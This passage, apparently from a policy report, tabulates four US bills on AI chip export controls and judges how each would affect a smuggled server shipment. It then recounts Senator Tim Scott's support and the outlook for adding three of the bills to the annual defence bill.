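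| Bill | What it would do | Effect on a shipment like October's |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Almost none, since smugglers do not apply for licences |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for chips abroad | Might help investigators trace the servers afterwards |
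| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment | None |
| Remote Access Security Act | Bring rented computing power under export controls | None, or a stronger motive to smuggle |

Scott first signalled support for the bills on 3 December, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three from the July package, and Bloomberg expected the text within days. The three bills' chances looked good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But the Senate's 2025 defence bill also included the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators removed it before the final vote.
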